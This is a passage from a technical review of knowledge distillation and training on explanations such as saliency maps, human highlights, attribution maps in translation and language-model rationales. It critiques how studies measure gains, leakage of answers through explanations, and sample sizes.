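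Both losses together also reduced the error on a second dataset, from 1.351 to 1.275 metres, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the maps. On an earlier student network that already had its own form of distillation, switching to the two new losses reduced the error only from 2.009 to 2.005 metres. It also raised the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, from 4.617 to 4.676 metres.

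The maps show which regions increase the network's average predicted distance over the whole image. They don't show how the network estimates the distance to a particular car, so even a perfect match would leave much of the teacher's behaviour unexplained.

### Better accuracy and closer copying

In these results, adding saliency maps improves accuracy most when training data are scarce or contain a misleading clue. With plenty of ordinary data, the gain over distillation alone is usually below one point. *Improving Knowledge Distillation with Teacher's Explanation* (Chowdhury, Liang and colleagues, 2023) also reports that explanations improve on distillation alone, with teachers that explain groups of features.

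It is harder to judge whether the maps help a student copy its teacher. The studies of attention transfer, overlays and depth estimation trained the student partly on gold labels and scored it mainly against those labels. A map that points to the object in the picture could raise that score no matter which teacher produced it. Even the agreement figures from Parchami-Araghi and colleagues reflect both this general help and what the student learned about its particular teacher.

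An experiment with a second, independent teacher could test whether the maps convey something specific to the first teacher or only where objects are, much like the test that Stanton and colleagues used for ordinary distillation. The experimenter would keep the first teacher's probabilities but take the maps from a second teacher of equal accuracy. If the student's agreement with the first teacher rose as much as it did with the first teacher's own maps, the maps would be conveying only where objects are.

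Some papers present similarity between teacher and student heatmaps as evidence that distillation has passed on the teacher's reasoning. Mir and Rizvi (2025), in *Explainable Knowledge Distillation for Efficient Medical Image Classification*, trained students on labels and teacher predictions for X-rays and tissue images, then showed the students' heatmaps beside the teacher's. No student was trained on explanations, so the comparison cannot show whether they help. Similar heatmaps also don't establish that the teacher's reasoning was passed on, because two networks that separately learned to recognise pneumonia would probably both highlight the lungs.

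## People as teachers and people as students

Most of the explanations described so far came from trained networks or from programs that contain the correct rule, but in an early experiment on learning from highlights, they came from a person. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, trained a classifier on film reviews that one of them had highlighted. Under the guidelines, the annotator was to highlight words and phrases that indicated whether someone should see the film, but could miss some. The 1,800 reviews average 8.6 highlighted passages each.

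The student was a support vector machine that gives a weight to each of 17,744 words and punctuation marks and adds up the weights of those that occur in a review. For every highlighted passage, Zaidan and colleagues made a contrast example, which is a copy of the review without that passage. The classifier should be less sure of its verdict on the copy. Let $w$ be the weights, $x$ the review, $v_j$ the copy without passage $j$, and $y$ the label (+1 or −1). Ordinary training asks for $y\,(w \cdot x) \ge 1$, and the contrast examples add

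$$y\,(w \cdot x - w \cdot v_j) \ge \mu.$$

Training can violate either condition at a cost, and the researchers tuned the margin $\mu$ on held-out reviews.

Suppose the annotator highlights "dull and poorly acted" in a negative review. The word "and" also occurs elsewhere in the review, so the copy lacks only "dull", "poorly" and "acted". Apart from a scaling factor, the new condition is that the weights of these three words sum to $-\mu$ or less. The student therefore learns both that the words matter and in which direction. A highlight made from an attribution often doesn't show the direction, because it may include words that count against the teacher's answer.

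With 800 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 86.9% to 89.3%. With 1,600, they raised it from 88.5% to 92.2%, which removes about a third of the errors. These figures are averages over nine overlapping training sets, all tested on the same 200 reviews. The theory described earlier predicts that gains shrink as labels accumulate, but here the gain grew. A student that has to learn thousands of word weights from scratch may need far more than 1,600 reviews before the gain starts to shrink.

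Highlighting also takes time that an annotator could spend labelling more reviews. Labelling and highlighting a review took three of four annotators 1.6 to 2.4 times as long as labelling alone, and it took the fourth 4.5 times as long. If it takes twice as long, an annotator could label and highlight 800 reviews in the time needed to label 1,600. The 800 highlighted reviews gave slightly higher accuracy than the 1,600 labelled ones (89.3% against 88.5%). Highlighting only half of the 800 takes less time and gave 89.2%.

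The annotators differed in how much they marked, from 5 passages per review to 11, but at least three quarters of each person's highlights overlapped with someone else's. In a few cases, two people marked the same passage as evidence for opposite verdicts, for example one that begins "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together". Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, treated highlights as the noisy product of an annotator's choices and built a probabilistic model of those choices.

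### The same highlights with BERT

Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on these highlighted reviews before turning to machine teachers. They also used questions for which people had supplied answers and links between the question and the passage. In both cases the teacher is a person, so the teacher's answers are the gold labels. The table gives all the results, including some that appeared earlier, with accuracy for the reviews and word-overlap F1 for the questions.

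| Training | 600 reviews | 900 | 1,200 | 500 questions | 1,500 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 75.5 | 79.0 | 81.1 | 28.9 | 43.7 | 49.0 |
| Multitask learning | 75.2 | 80.0 | 82.5 | 29.7 | 42.7 | 49.2 |
| Attention regularisation | 81.5 | 83.1 | 84.0 | 31.2 | 47.2 | 52.6 |
| Attention alignment | | | | 37.3 | 49.6 | 54.0 |

The gain from attention regularisation on reviews fell from 6.0 points to 2.9 as the data doubled, and the gain from attention alignment on questions fell from 8.4 to 5.0. BERT did about as well with 600 highlighted reviews as with 1,200 plain ones. If highlighting doubles the annotator's time, the two sets would take equally long to annotate.

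BERT had a lot of room to improve here. Zaidan and colleagues' support vector machine scored higher with 800 reviews without highlights than BERT did with 1,200 highlighted ones, although the test reviews may differ. BERT can process at most 512 tokens at once, and these reviews average roughly 700 words, so it may have missed part of the text.

The comparison doesn't include random highlights, but another test bears on whether their content mattered. Pruthi and colleagues deleted marked words from the highlights in steps of 10% and trained a student on each version. The correlation between the share deleted and the student's score was −0.72. If the added loss helped regardless of which words were marked, it should have kept helping while some marks remained. The test only removed correct words, so it doesn't show what happens when highlights include wrong ones.

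### Which human highlights help

Other researchers found smaller gains. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) investigated why, using three tasks in which the student judges a statement against a text. In MultiRC, the statement is a proposed answer to a question about a passage. In FEVER, it is a factual claim to check against Wikipedia. The third task is e-SNLI, the sentence-pair task described earlier.

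Carton and colleagues first trained BERT on full texts, then tested it on only the highlighted words of new texts. Accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, but fell from 90.2% to 89.4% on FEVER and from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI. BERT's training had not included such fragments, which could explain the falls. When they added fragments to the training data, accuracy on e-SNLI came close to 100%. They attributed this to leakage, because the highlighting instructions in e-SNLI differed by label.

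The MultiRC highlights had the clearest potential, but they did not always help. BERT answered 26% of the questions wrong when it read only the highlight, although it would have answered about a quarter of those correctly with the full text. These figures imply that reading only the highlight corrected BERT on about 13% of all questions and misled it on about 7%. A passage that is enough for a person may leave out context that the model needs.

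Carton and colleagues then damaged the MultiRC highlights. Deleting about 40% of the highlighted words removed the whole advantage over the full text, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, a highlight had to keep more than 90% of its words to help at all.

This helps explain why a common way of training on highlights fails. One BERT learns to predict the human highlight, and a second BERT answers from the words the first selects, so the pair needs no human highlights at test time. On MultiRC, the first network found only 53% of the words people had marked, below the 60% needed. The pair scored 67.0%, worse than an ordinary BERT. It also did worse on e-SNLI (87.8% against 89.7%) and only slightly better on FEVER (90.7% against 90.2%).

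The researchers then changed the training to penalise missed words more heavily, to select whole sentences, and to tag the selected words instead of hiding the others. The best version found 78% of the marked words on MultiRC and scored 71.2%, gaining about half as much as BERT did from reading the human highlights themselves. The best versions reached 91.5% on FEVER and 90.1% on e-SNLI, though the e-SNLI gain was not statistically significant. Each figure is the best of 72 variants (36 for e-SNLI), so selection may account for part of each gain. Ignoring the highlights from which BERT could not answer correctly made no difference or lowered accuracy, possibly because it left less training data.

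In all these tasks, the evidence is in a few places. In a film review, it is usually spread over many phrases, so the highlights can miss some of them and still indicate the right verdict. This may be why Zaidan and colleagues found that annotators didn't need to be thorough. Keeping a random subset of the highlights in every review worked about as well as keeping all the highlights in only some of the reviews.

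### Tests on unfamiliar data

Training on highlights might lead a student to use better evidence without raising its score on familiar data, where shortcuts also work. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) therefore tested students on datasets outside their training data. The student was BigBird, a transformer that can read up to 4,096 tokens. They trained it on SST, a set of short film reviews, for sentiment analysis and on e-SNLI for inference between sentences.

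The researchers trained the student to bring its explanations closer to the human highlights, using three explanation methods and six measures of distance. One method was a separate network that learns to produce explanations. The table gives the range of scores across the six measures, with each score averaged over three runs. Sentiment scores are accuracies and inference scores are F1.

| Explanation matched to the highlights | SST | Amazon (new) | Yelp (new) | Long film reviews (new) | e-SNLI | MNLI (new) |
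|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Attention | 93.9–94.9 | 91.4–92.2 | 93.9–94.8 | 94.8–96.7 | 76.0–77.4 | 48.6–51.3 |
| Gradient × input | 94.1–94.6 | 89.5–92.0 | 88.0–94.6 | 84.5–95.5 | 73.7–79.1 | 46.6–55.3 |
| Learned explainer | 93.8–94.7 | 85.1–90.2 | 82.3–93.4 | 74.7–94.5 | 69.1–74.7 | 40.9–47.0 |

Joshi and colleagues report no significant gain on the datasets used for training, although five of the six gradient × input variants scored nearly three points higher on e-SNLI. On new data, attention regularisation helped whichever distance measure was used. Results for the other two methods ranged from large gains to large losses.

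Some of the gain on long film reviews may come from avoiding bad training runs, as in Ferreira and colleagues' experiments. Without highlights, the three runs averaged 89.8% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs at about 94% and one at 82% would produce those figures. In that case, the highlights would have added only one to three points to a good run.

Joshi and colleagues also replaced the individual highlights with word lists, marking every word in a general dictionary of sentiment. On Yelp and the long film reviews, students trained with attention or gradient × input did about as well with the lists as with the highlights. With one of the two distance measures, the lists also worked at least as well on pairs of reviews in which someone had edited the text to reverse its verdict. The student may therefore have gained mostly from learning which words express sentiment, and little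 from a person's judgement about a particular review. The lists were less useful on artificial sentences that test specific skills, such as handling negation.

The results for partial highlighting are erratic. With gradient × input, accuracy on long film reviews was 89.8% without highlights, 92.4% when a random 5% of the training examples had them, 86.2% at 15%, 89.8% at 50% and 95.5% at 100%. Three runs are probably too few to measure these effects.

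Joshi and colleagues claim that half an hour of highlighting is worth about as much as 24 hours of labelling, but the two look equally good on the edited pairs because neither had a measurable effect. They estimate that an annotator can highlight 16 sentences in half an hour and label 615 new ones in 24 hours. A student with no extra annotation got both versions right in 71.8% of cases, compared with 72.2% after the highlighting and 71.6% after the labelling, with standard deviations of 4 to 9 points. After 48 hours, labelling raised the figure to 77.1%.

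The mixed results that Kamp and colleagues published in 2025 fit this pattern, since BERT's largest improvement was on unfamiliar topics.

### People who try to predict a model

Studies with people as students use much smaller samples. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether explanations help people predict the outputs of two classifiers. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 answers from 39 tests. One classifier judged sentences from film reviews, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000.

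In one of their two tests, people saw no explanations while making predictions. Each person studied 16 examples with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They next studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the classifier's output on the same new inputs again. The classifier was wrong on half of these inputs, so a person who always gave the correct answer would score 50%. The test treats the whole change in score between the two rounds as the effect of explanations. Seeing the examples a second time could also raise scores, which should have made an improvement easier to find.

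None of the five explanation methods produced a clear effect. The average changes in this test ranged from −2.6 to +5.7 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about ±9 to ±12 points, so the test could miss a benefit as large as the one BERT got from attention highlights.

In the other test, people saw the explanation of one prediction and had to predict the classifier's output on an altered version of the same input. In this test, a method that compares the input with a typical example (a prototype) raised accuracy by 9.5 points. LIME raised accuracy on the census data by 11.3 points when Hase and Bansal combined the two tests. Of 20 comparisons, only these two were significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about one such result.

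People were also poor judges of which explanations helped them. Hase and Bansal asked them to rate whether each explanation showed why the classifier made its prediction, and found no evidence that people made more accurate predictions with explanations they rated higher. A preference ranking, such as the one volunteers gave SMaT's image explanations, therefore can't replace a test of what people learn.

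### Sample size and prior beliefs

Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar study with 30 crowdworkers in three groups. Each worker saw 40 film reviews with the BERT teacher's predictions and highlights, then predicted its output on 20 reviews without highlights. Average accuracy was 68% with LIME highlights, 69% with attention highlights and 75% with random ones. None of the differences was significant (the smallest p-value was 0.14, for attention against random). The study had no group that trained without highlights, so it did not test whether any of the highlights helped.

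The sample was much too small to detect gains the size of the machine students'. Each group gave 200 answers, from ten workers with 20 reviews each. Even if every answer were independent, the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 4.6 points. An 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference would require about 8,200 answers per group, or more than 400 workers per group. Differences in skill between workers would raise that number.

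Prior beliefs are another problem, because people can tell whether a film review is positive without any training. The annotators of Zaidan and colleagues agreed with the gold labels on 92% to 97% of reviews, and the BERT teacher is right on 93.5%. A person who is right on 95% of reviews and has never seen the teacher would match it on about 89% if their mistakes were unrelated. That leaves little room for improvement, and someone who tries to guess the teacher's rare errors may do worse than someone who just judges the review.

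Pruthi and colleagues avoided this by choosing reviews so that the teacher was wrong on half of them, as Hase and Bansal had done. A worker who judged every review correctly would then score 50%. But this also makes the task different from the machine students' task, because success now depends mostly on predicting the teacher's errors. The workers scored 68% to 75%. They may have learned something about those errors, or they may have misread some of the same ambiguous reviews as the teacher.

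### Word weights that people could use

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) uses the task of telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, about which people have few useful beliefs. People are right about 60% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a BERT classifier and 87.8% for a linear one. Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in 90 minutes. A test review followed every two training reviews, because participants in Hase and Bansal's study had found it hard to remember what they had learned.

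Participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the review so that the classifier became less confident in that output, without changing the experience the review described. They could replace "My husband and I" with "We", for example, but could not invent rude staff. The classifier responded to each edit within seconds, so people could test their ideas. Highlights appeared only on the training reviews.

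None of the explanations clearly helped people guess the model's output. For the linear classifier, accuracy was 53.1% without explanations and 54.5% for people who had seen its word weights. Removing prior beliefs had also removed most of what people could use to guess.

The editing task was more sensitive. During training, people who could see the linear classifier's word weights changed its prediction on 36.7% of reviews, compared with 8.2% for the others. On the test reviews, where the weights were hidden, the rates were 16.0% and 15.0%. The first group still lowered the classifier's confidence more, by an average of 8.9 points compared with 5.9. Most of the advantage therefore came from seeing the weights, and only a small part from what people had learned.

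Highlights from LIME and integrated gradients did not help people lower the BERT classifier's confidence on the test reviews. Arora and colleagues also trained a linear model to imitate BERT, which made it BERT's student. Showing participants the linear model's word weights, along with a list of the words with the largest weights, did help them lower BERT's confidence.

### Why a model can learn from highlights that people can't use

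Arora and colleagues' linear weights are probably easier for a person to learn from than ordinary highlights, because a word has the same weight in every review. Someone who learns that "family" counts towards "fake" can apply that to other reviews. LIME and integrated gradients explain one prediction at a time, so the same word may get a different score in the next review. A network can average these scores over thousands of reviews, but a person who sees 20 has to find the pattern in a few examples and remember it.

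The weights also show which label a word supports and how strongly. A student given only highlights has to work this out from the labels. BERT had at least 500 labelled reviews to learn this from in the experiments with machine teachers, while the crowdworkers had 40.

The student's prior knowledge may matter just as much. A highlight on "dreadfully boring" can help a network that is still learning which words express an opinion, and the success of the sentiment dictionaries suggests that this is much of what highlights teach. Crowdworkers already know which words express an opinion, so to predict the teacher better they would have to notice where its highlights depart from a sensible reading. They might dismiss those highlights as noise.

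Finally, a person can ignore the highlights, whereas attention regularisation penalises a network for every departure from them. This difference is unlikely to be the main obstacle. More than 40% of all the edits in the hotel study fell on highlighted words, so people did respond to the highlights, even those from which they learned nothing measurable about BERT.

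## Experiments that also give the explanation at test time

When a student sees explanations only during training, any gain has to come from something it learned. But a student that also receives the teacher's explanation of every test input may score higher just because the explanation reveals the answer.

An extreme case is the teacher from the first section that highlights the first word for "no" and the second word for "yes". This is leakage: the explanation reveals the answer by its form and conveys nothing about how the teacher reached it. (In training-only tests, a similar code clearly helped only the plain BiLSTM.)

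Honest explanations can also reveal the teacher's answer. The words "dreadfully boring" may be what a teacher responded to, but highlighting them also shows that its answer was negative. Pruthi and colleagues therefore consider test-time scores a poor way to tell good explanations from trivial ones. They make the same objection to ROAR, a benchmark for image explanations that removes the pixels an explanation ranks highest and retrains the model. A dishonest teacher could rank the pixels in a different fixed order for each answer, and the pattern of missing pixels would then reveal the answer.

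### A game with an explainer and a layperson

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, built their whole measurement on explanations at test time. A classifier $C$ labels a text $x$. An explainer with access to the label picks out a few words as a message $m$. A layperson $L$, which can be a person or a simple model, receives the message and guesses the label. The communication success rate is the share of $N$ texts on which the guess matches the classifier's label:

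$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{L(m_n) = C(x_n)\}.$$

A linear model in the layperson's role saw ten words from each IMDb film review. It matched the classifier on 67.3% of reviews when the words were random, 86.3% when they had the largest gradient × input scores, and 93.1% when they had the highest attention weights. The layperson doesn't see the rest of the review, so an explanation succeeds in this game by revealing the label. Very long messages worked less well, because a layperson that receives most of the review has to classify it itself.

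Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together. Such a pair can settle on a code made of punctuation marks, so Treviso and Martins banned very common words such as "the" from the messages and, by the end of training, showed the explainer the classifier's label only 20% of the time. They also trained the explainer to predict the classifier's internal representation of the text.

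Pruthi and colleagues think such constraints probably solve only part of the problem. Two ordinary words can serve as a code just as well as two punctuation marks, and an explainer that can predict the classifier's internal state can infer the label without being given it.

A test on sentence pairs suggests that a code did emerge. The layperson had to judge how the second sentence relates to the first, given the whole second sentence but only a few words of the first. With the jointly trained explainer, which sent 2.8 words on average, the machine layperson matched the classifier on 93.5% of 200 pairs, while people who received the same words matched it on only 58.0%. With the four words that had the highest attention weights, the machine matched it on 76.5% and people on 72.0%. Treviso and Martins conclude only that this task needs more sophisticated explainers.

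On film reviews, the trained explainer sent 2.7 words on average, and people matched the classifier's verdict 96.8% of the time. People could clearly understand these messages, but the messages may not describe how the classifier reached its verdict. An explainer with access to the verdict could send "wonderful" from any positive review that contains the word, even if the classifier had relied on other words.

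### A score adjusted for leakage

In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to measure what a written explanation contributes beyond leakage. Their student, the pretrained language model T5, learns to predict another model's answers. During training they randomly hide the input or the explanation, so that the same student can later predict from either one alone or from both.

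If the student gets the answer right from the explanation alone, they count that example as leaking ($k_i = 1$), and otherwise as non-leaking ($k_i = 0$). Within each group, they subtract the student's accuracy without explanations from its accuracy with them. The final score is the plain average of the two differences:

$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\big).$$

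Here $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i]$ is 1 if the student predicts the model's answer correctly from the input and the explanation, and $n_k$ is the size of the group.

Suppose 90 of 100 examples leak. Among those 90, explanations raise the number of correct predictions from 75 to 84, a gain of 10 percentage points. Among the other 10, they lower it from 6 to 4, a loss of 20 points. Accuracy over all 100 examples rises by 7 points, but the adjusted score is −5.

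The leaking group is usually much larger, and the equal weights stop it from dominating. Hase and colleagues estimate that 85% of human explanations leak in a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, and 97% in e-SNLI. They don't regard leakage as a fault in itself, since a good reason often points to the answer.

The adjustment can change which explanations score highest. On the common-sense questions, T5 predicted one model's answers 92.3% of the time when given that model's explanations, and people's answers 90.1% of the time when given people's explanations. After the adjustment, the model's explanations scored −1.3 and people's explanations scored 14.7.

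Pruthi and colleagues object that it is unclear how averaging the two groups solves the problem. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and the score is undefined. If all but one leak, they expect a high score even for trivial explanations. Suppose the student is right 60% of the time without explanations and always right with a leaking one. The gain in the leaking group is then 40 points. If the explanation makes no difference on the one remaining example, the adjusted score is 20. If it corrects the student there, the score is 70, and if it misleads the student, the score is −30.

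Real datasets are less extreme, but in e-SNLI about 3% of the human explanations determine half of the score. The objection also applies to larger groups, because the score in the leaking group compares a student that has received the answer with one that hasn't, so the overall score still includes the benefit of the leak at half weight.

The split between leaking and non-leaking explanations is also imprecise. Three of the researchers did T5's task on 600 examples, trying to guess the answer from the explanation alone. They succeeded for 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as non-leaking. Human ratings would not avoid the problem, because crowdworkers' ratings depended more on whether an explanation leaked the answer than on whether it helped T5 when combined with the input.

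Hase and colleagues also trained models to write explanations that help the student, with a penalty for leakage. In one case this cut the share of leaking explanations from 85.6% to 75.2%, but only one of the four models trained this way had a significantly better adjusted score. (Some newer studies put the explanation in a language model's prompt and use the model as a judge, which the next section covers.)

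### Translation with the teacher's attribution maps

In machine translation, an explanation can be an attribution map, a grid showing how much each token of the source sentence contributed to each token of the translation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) gave such maps to a student model both in training and at test time.

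A teacher can compute a map only for a finished translation. In the main experiment, that translation is the human reference, which the researchers also use to score the student's output. The student therefore receives information derived from the words it should produce. Nourbakhsh and colleagues call this an oracle setting and treat the scores as a way to compare explanation methods, not as ordinary translation results. The scores don't measure what a student would retain without the maps.

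The two teachers were Marian-MT, with 74 million parameters, and mBART, with 610 million. The student had the same architecture as Marian-MT but started from random weights. It trained on 220,000 sentence pairs each for German-to-English, French-to-English and Arabic-to-English translation.

The researchers rescaled each column of the map to run from 0 to 1, which gives a grid $E'$. They then combined it with the student's attention scores $A$, before the softmax turns those scores into weights, in one of four ways:

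$$A + E', \qquad A \odot E', \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(A + E'), \qquad E'.$$

The second multiplies the two grids entry by entry, and the fourth discards the student's own scores. Multiplication almost always worked best and averaging worst. For German, with one of the best methods, BLEU (a measure of word-sequence overlap from 0 to 100) was 25.8 without maps, 40.2 with averaging and 45.8 with multiplication.

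The softmax may explain this. Adding a number between 0 and 1 to a score changes the ratio between two attention weights by a factor of at most $e \approx 2.7$. Multiplying by the map rescales the student's scores, which training can make as large as necessary, so the map can have a much stronger effect.

The table shows the average gain in BLEU across the three language pairs when the researchers multiplied the maps into the encoder, the part of the student that processes the source sentence. In the last column, the teacher's translations replace the human references.

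| Attribution method | Human references, Marian-MT maps | Human references, mBART maps | Teacher's translations, Marian-MT maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 25.0 | 31.6 | 24.2 |
| Attention | 24.8 | 26.1 | 24.2 |
| Layer gradient × activation | 14.5 | 13.6 | 18.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.0 | 8.6 | 16.1 |
| Gradient norm | 10.8 | 9.0 | 15.1 |
| DeepLIFT | 10.8 | 9.0 | 11.6 |
| Gradient × input | 10.6 | 8.5 | 11.3 |
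| Gradient SHAP | 5.7 | 4.0 | 5.9 |

Value Zeroing sets one token's value vector to zero in the attention mechanism and measures how much another token's representation changes. Layer gradient × activation applies gradient × input to the encoder's last layer. Gradient SHAP averages gradients over noisy inputs and random baselines.

Attention is among the best methods in these experiments, as it was when Pruthi and colleagues' students saw highlights only in training. But mBART's attention maps put most of their weight on the last source token. For German, these maps lowered BLEU by 1 to 2 points when the researchers applied them by adding, averaging or replacing, and raised it by 12.9 points when the researchers applied them by multiplying.

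### Copying the teacher's translations

The experiment in the last column comes closest to measuring how well a student copies its teacher. The teacher translates each sentence, the researchers compute the map for that translation, and BLEU measures how closely the student's output matches the teacher's translation. Without maps, the student scored 54.6 for German, 53.4 for French and 59.5 for Arabic, much higher than its scores against human references. The best maps raised these scores to 75.4, 83.0 and 82.8, gains of about 20 to 30 points.

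These gains are much larger than those in most training-only experiments, but the maps still come from the exact translation that the student has to reproduce. So the gains may come partly from learning which source words the teacher uses for each part of a translation, and partly from information about the wording of this translation.

One published example shows how a map might reveal wording. The German sentence "Ich dachte, dass es damit beendet wäre" has the human reference translation "I thought that would be the end of it." Without maps, the student wrote "I thought it was finished." With Value Zeroing maps from Marian-MT, it wrote "I thought this might be the end of it", which has the same number of words as the reference and the same last five. Both translations are reasonable. The map has one column for each token of the reference, so it can reveal the reference's length and the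 order of its parts.

It is also suspicious that the maps helped in the encoder's self-attention, which relates source tokens only to one another. A map from source to translation would seem to belong in cross-attention, which the decoder uses to draw on the source as it generates each token of the translation. But there the maps usually lowered BLEU, by up to 27 points for Arabic, and the largest gain was 4.7.

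Nourbakhsh and colleagues find this counterintuitive and suggest that the encoder makes "future information accessible to the entire sequence". For cross-attention, they suspect that the student's wording soon departs from the reference, so the columns no longer match the tokens it is writing. Both explanations fit the idea that the maps are tied to one wording.

### Controls for leakage

As a check, Nourbakhsh and colleagues multiplied in random maps and nearly diagonal ones. BLEU fell by 2 to 3 points with the random maps and 3 to 4 with the diagonal ones, so the content of the real maps matters. But neither control contains information about the words of the translation, so the comparison can't distinguish useful alignment from leakage.

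A better control would use the teacher's map for a different correct translation of the same sentence, both in training and at test time. This map would still show how the teacher relates source words to English ones, but it would not come from the wording that the student has to match. Any remaining gain would be better evidence of useful alignment. Another test, similar to the one Hase and colleagues use, would be to train a network to predict the translation from the map alone. The researchers could also train with maps and leave them out at test time to find out what the student retains. They report none of these experiments.

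They do examine why some maps help more than others, using the Attributor, the map-reproducing transformer mentioned earlier. For each token of the translation, they measured the overlap between the three highest-scoring source tokens in the teacher's map and the three in the Attributor's. Across the eight attribution methods, this overlap had a correlation of 0.88 to 0.97 with the student's BLEU score, depending on the language pair and how the maps were combined. Similarity across the scores of all source tokens predicted BLEU much less well.

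These correlations are the main evidence that maps that are easier to reproduce help a student more, but they cover only eight methods, two of which are far ahead of the rest. The three most helpful methods also produce the most concentrated maps for Marian-MT. Concentrated maps may be easier to imitate, and they may also reveal more about the translation.

The Attributor also needs the finished translation as input, along with the source sentence. A network that predicted the map from the source sentence alone could supply maps for new sentences without this leak. Its errors would show how much of a map depends on the choice of translation.

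## Language models trained on a teacher's written explanations

A language model can learn to write the teacher's explanation itself, so nobody has to supply one at test time. The explanation can state the highlighted features in words or give a full line of reasoning. Hong and Roth trained the same kind of student on both types of explanation.

The teachers in Hong and Roth's study were Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They answered questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading test where the right answer is a phrase from a Wikipedia passage, or "NA" if the passage doesn't contain the answer. Hong and Roth built 1,204 pairs of questions, each pair about a single passage. The student, Qwen2.5-3B, learned from the teacher's response to the first question in a pair and had to predict the teacher's response to the second.

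The student's output has a field for the answer and a field for the explanation. Let $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{E}$ be the token positions in these two fields, $x$ the passage and question, and $y_t$ the token at position $t$. The loss for one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{t \in \mathcal{E}} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

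The student trains only on the answer when $\lambda = 0$, and also on the explanation when $\lambda > 0$. The second case is multitask learning with a text generator in place of the sequence labeller. Hong and Roth do not report the value of $\lambda$ they used.

The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the teacher's output. Hong and Roth turned the attributions into text using templates. One template reads "The model mainly relies on the sentence", followed by the top-scoring sentence. Others name the top-scoring word, or both. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the selected evidence as a fluent sentence. The teachers also generated their own explanations, either as a short justification after the answer or as step-by-step reasoning before it.

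The table shows the change in exact match, the percentage of questions on which the prediction matches the teacher's answer. The first two columns of figures are for trained students, and the last two are for a judge, a language model that receives the explanation in its prompt.

| Explanation | Student, Llama teacher | Student, Mistral teacher | Judge, Llama | Judge, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
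| Top sentence | −1.0 | 0.0 | 16.9 | 9.9 |
| Top word | −0.8 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −1.1 |
| Top sentence and word | −1.0 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 8.1 |
| Rewritten attribution | −0.7 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| Justification after the answer | 0.5 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 15.3 | 3.3 | 24.0 | 18.4 |

With the Qwen teacher, the three templates changed the student's score by 0.0 to 0.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning's lead over the other templates comes mostly from the Llama teacher, and with Mistral, the short justification helped slightly more. Hong and Roth nevertheless describe step-by-step reasoning as the only explanation that consistently helped students, which implies a gain with Qwen too.

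They report one result for each combination and mention no repeated runs or random seeds for the students. The changes correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 1,204, so the test apparently used the second question of every pair. The Llama gain is 184 questions, which is too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. The Mistral gain is about 40, and training with another seed might change it noticeably. If the training set consisted of the first question of every pair, the student made only about 150 weight updates, all on passages that reappeared in the test.

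### Why the highlights may have failed

A student may learn very little from writing "The model mainly relies on the sentence" and then copying a sentence from the passage, because the opening words never change and the copied sentence is already in its input. The amount of text does not explain the difference between this template and reasoning, since for Llama the sentence template averaged 36 words and the reasoning 31.

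The reasoning can also show why the teacher declined to answer. In one example, the teacher is asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded and writes that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine. Highlighting the sentence about the Western office would not show the student whether the teacher had found an answer in it or rejected it.

The training set may also have been too small. Pruthi and colleagues' BERT student needed more than 600 reviews before multitask learning with human highlights helped it, so a null result with 1,204 questions doesn't rule out a benefit from a larger training set. Oddly, exact match and word-overlap F1 both changed by exactly zero for Qwen with the template that names both sentence and word. Two separately trained students would normally differ on at least a few answers, so either the explanation loss had almost no effect or the table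 contains an error.

### Reasoning before or after the answer

The Llama gain could come from better weights or, as with the maze students, from the extra computation of writing out steps before the answer at test time. Both of Hong and Roth's students write an explanation and an answer at test time. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Hong and Roth give the output as a pair with the answer first. If the students write in that order, the whole gain must come from training. However, their prompt for collecting the teachers' step-by-step reasoning asks for the reasoning first, and they print no example of a student's output.

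If the students kept the teacher's order, with the reasoning before the answer, the comparison would be unfair to the answer-only student. It would have learned to answer after the teacher's reasoning, but at test time it would have to rely on reasoning it was never trained to write. Requiring both students to give only the answer would avoid this problem.

### The same explanations in a judge's prompt

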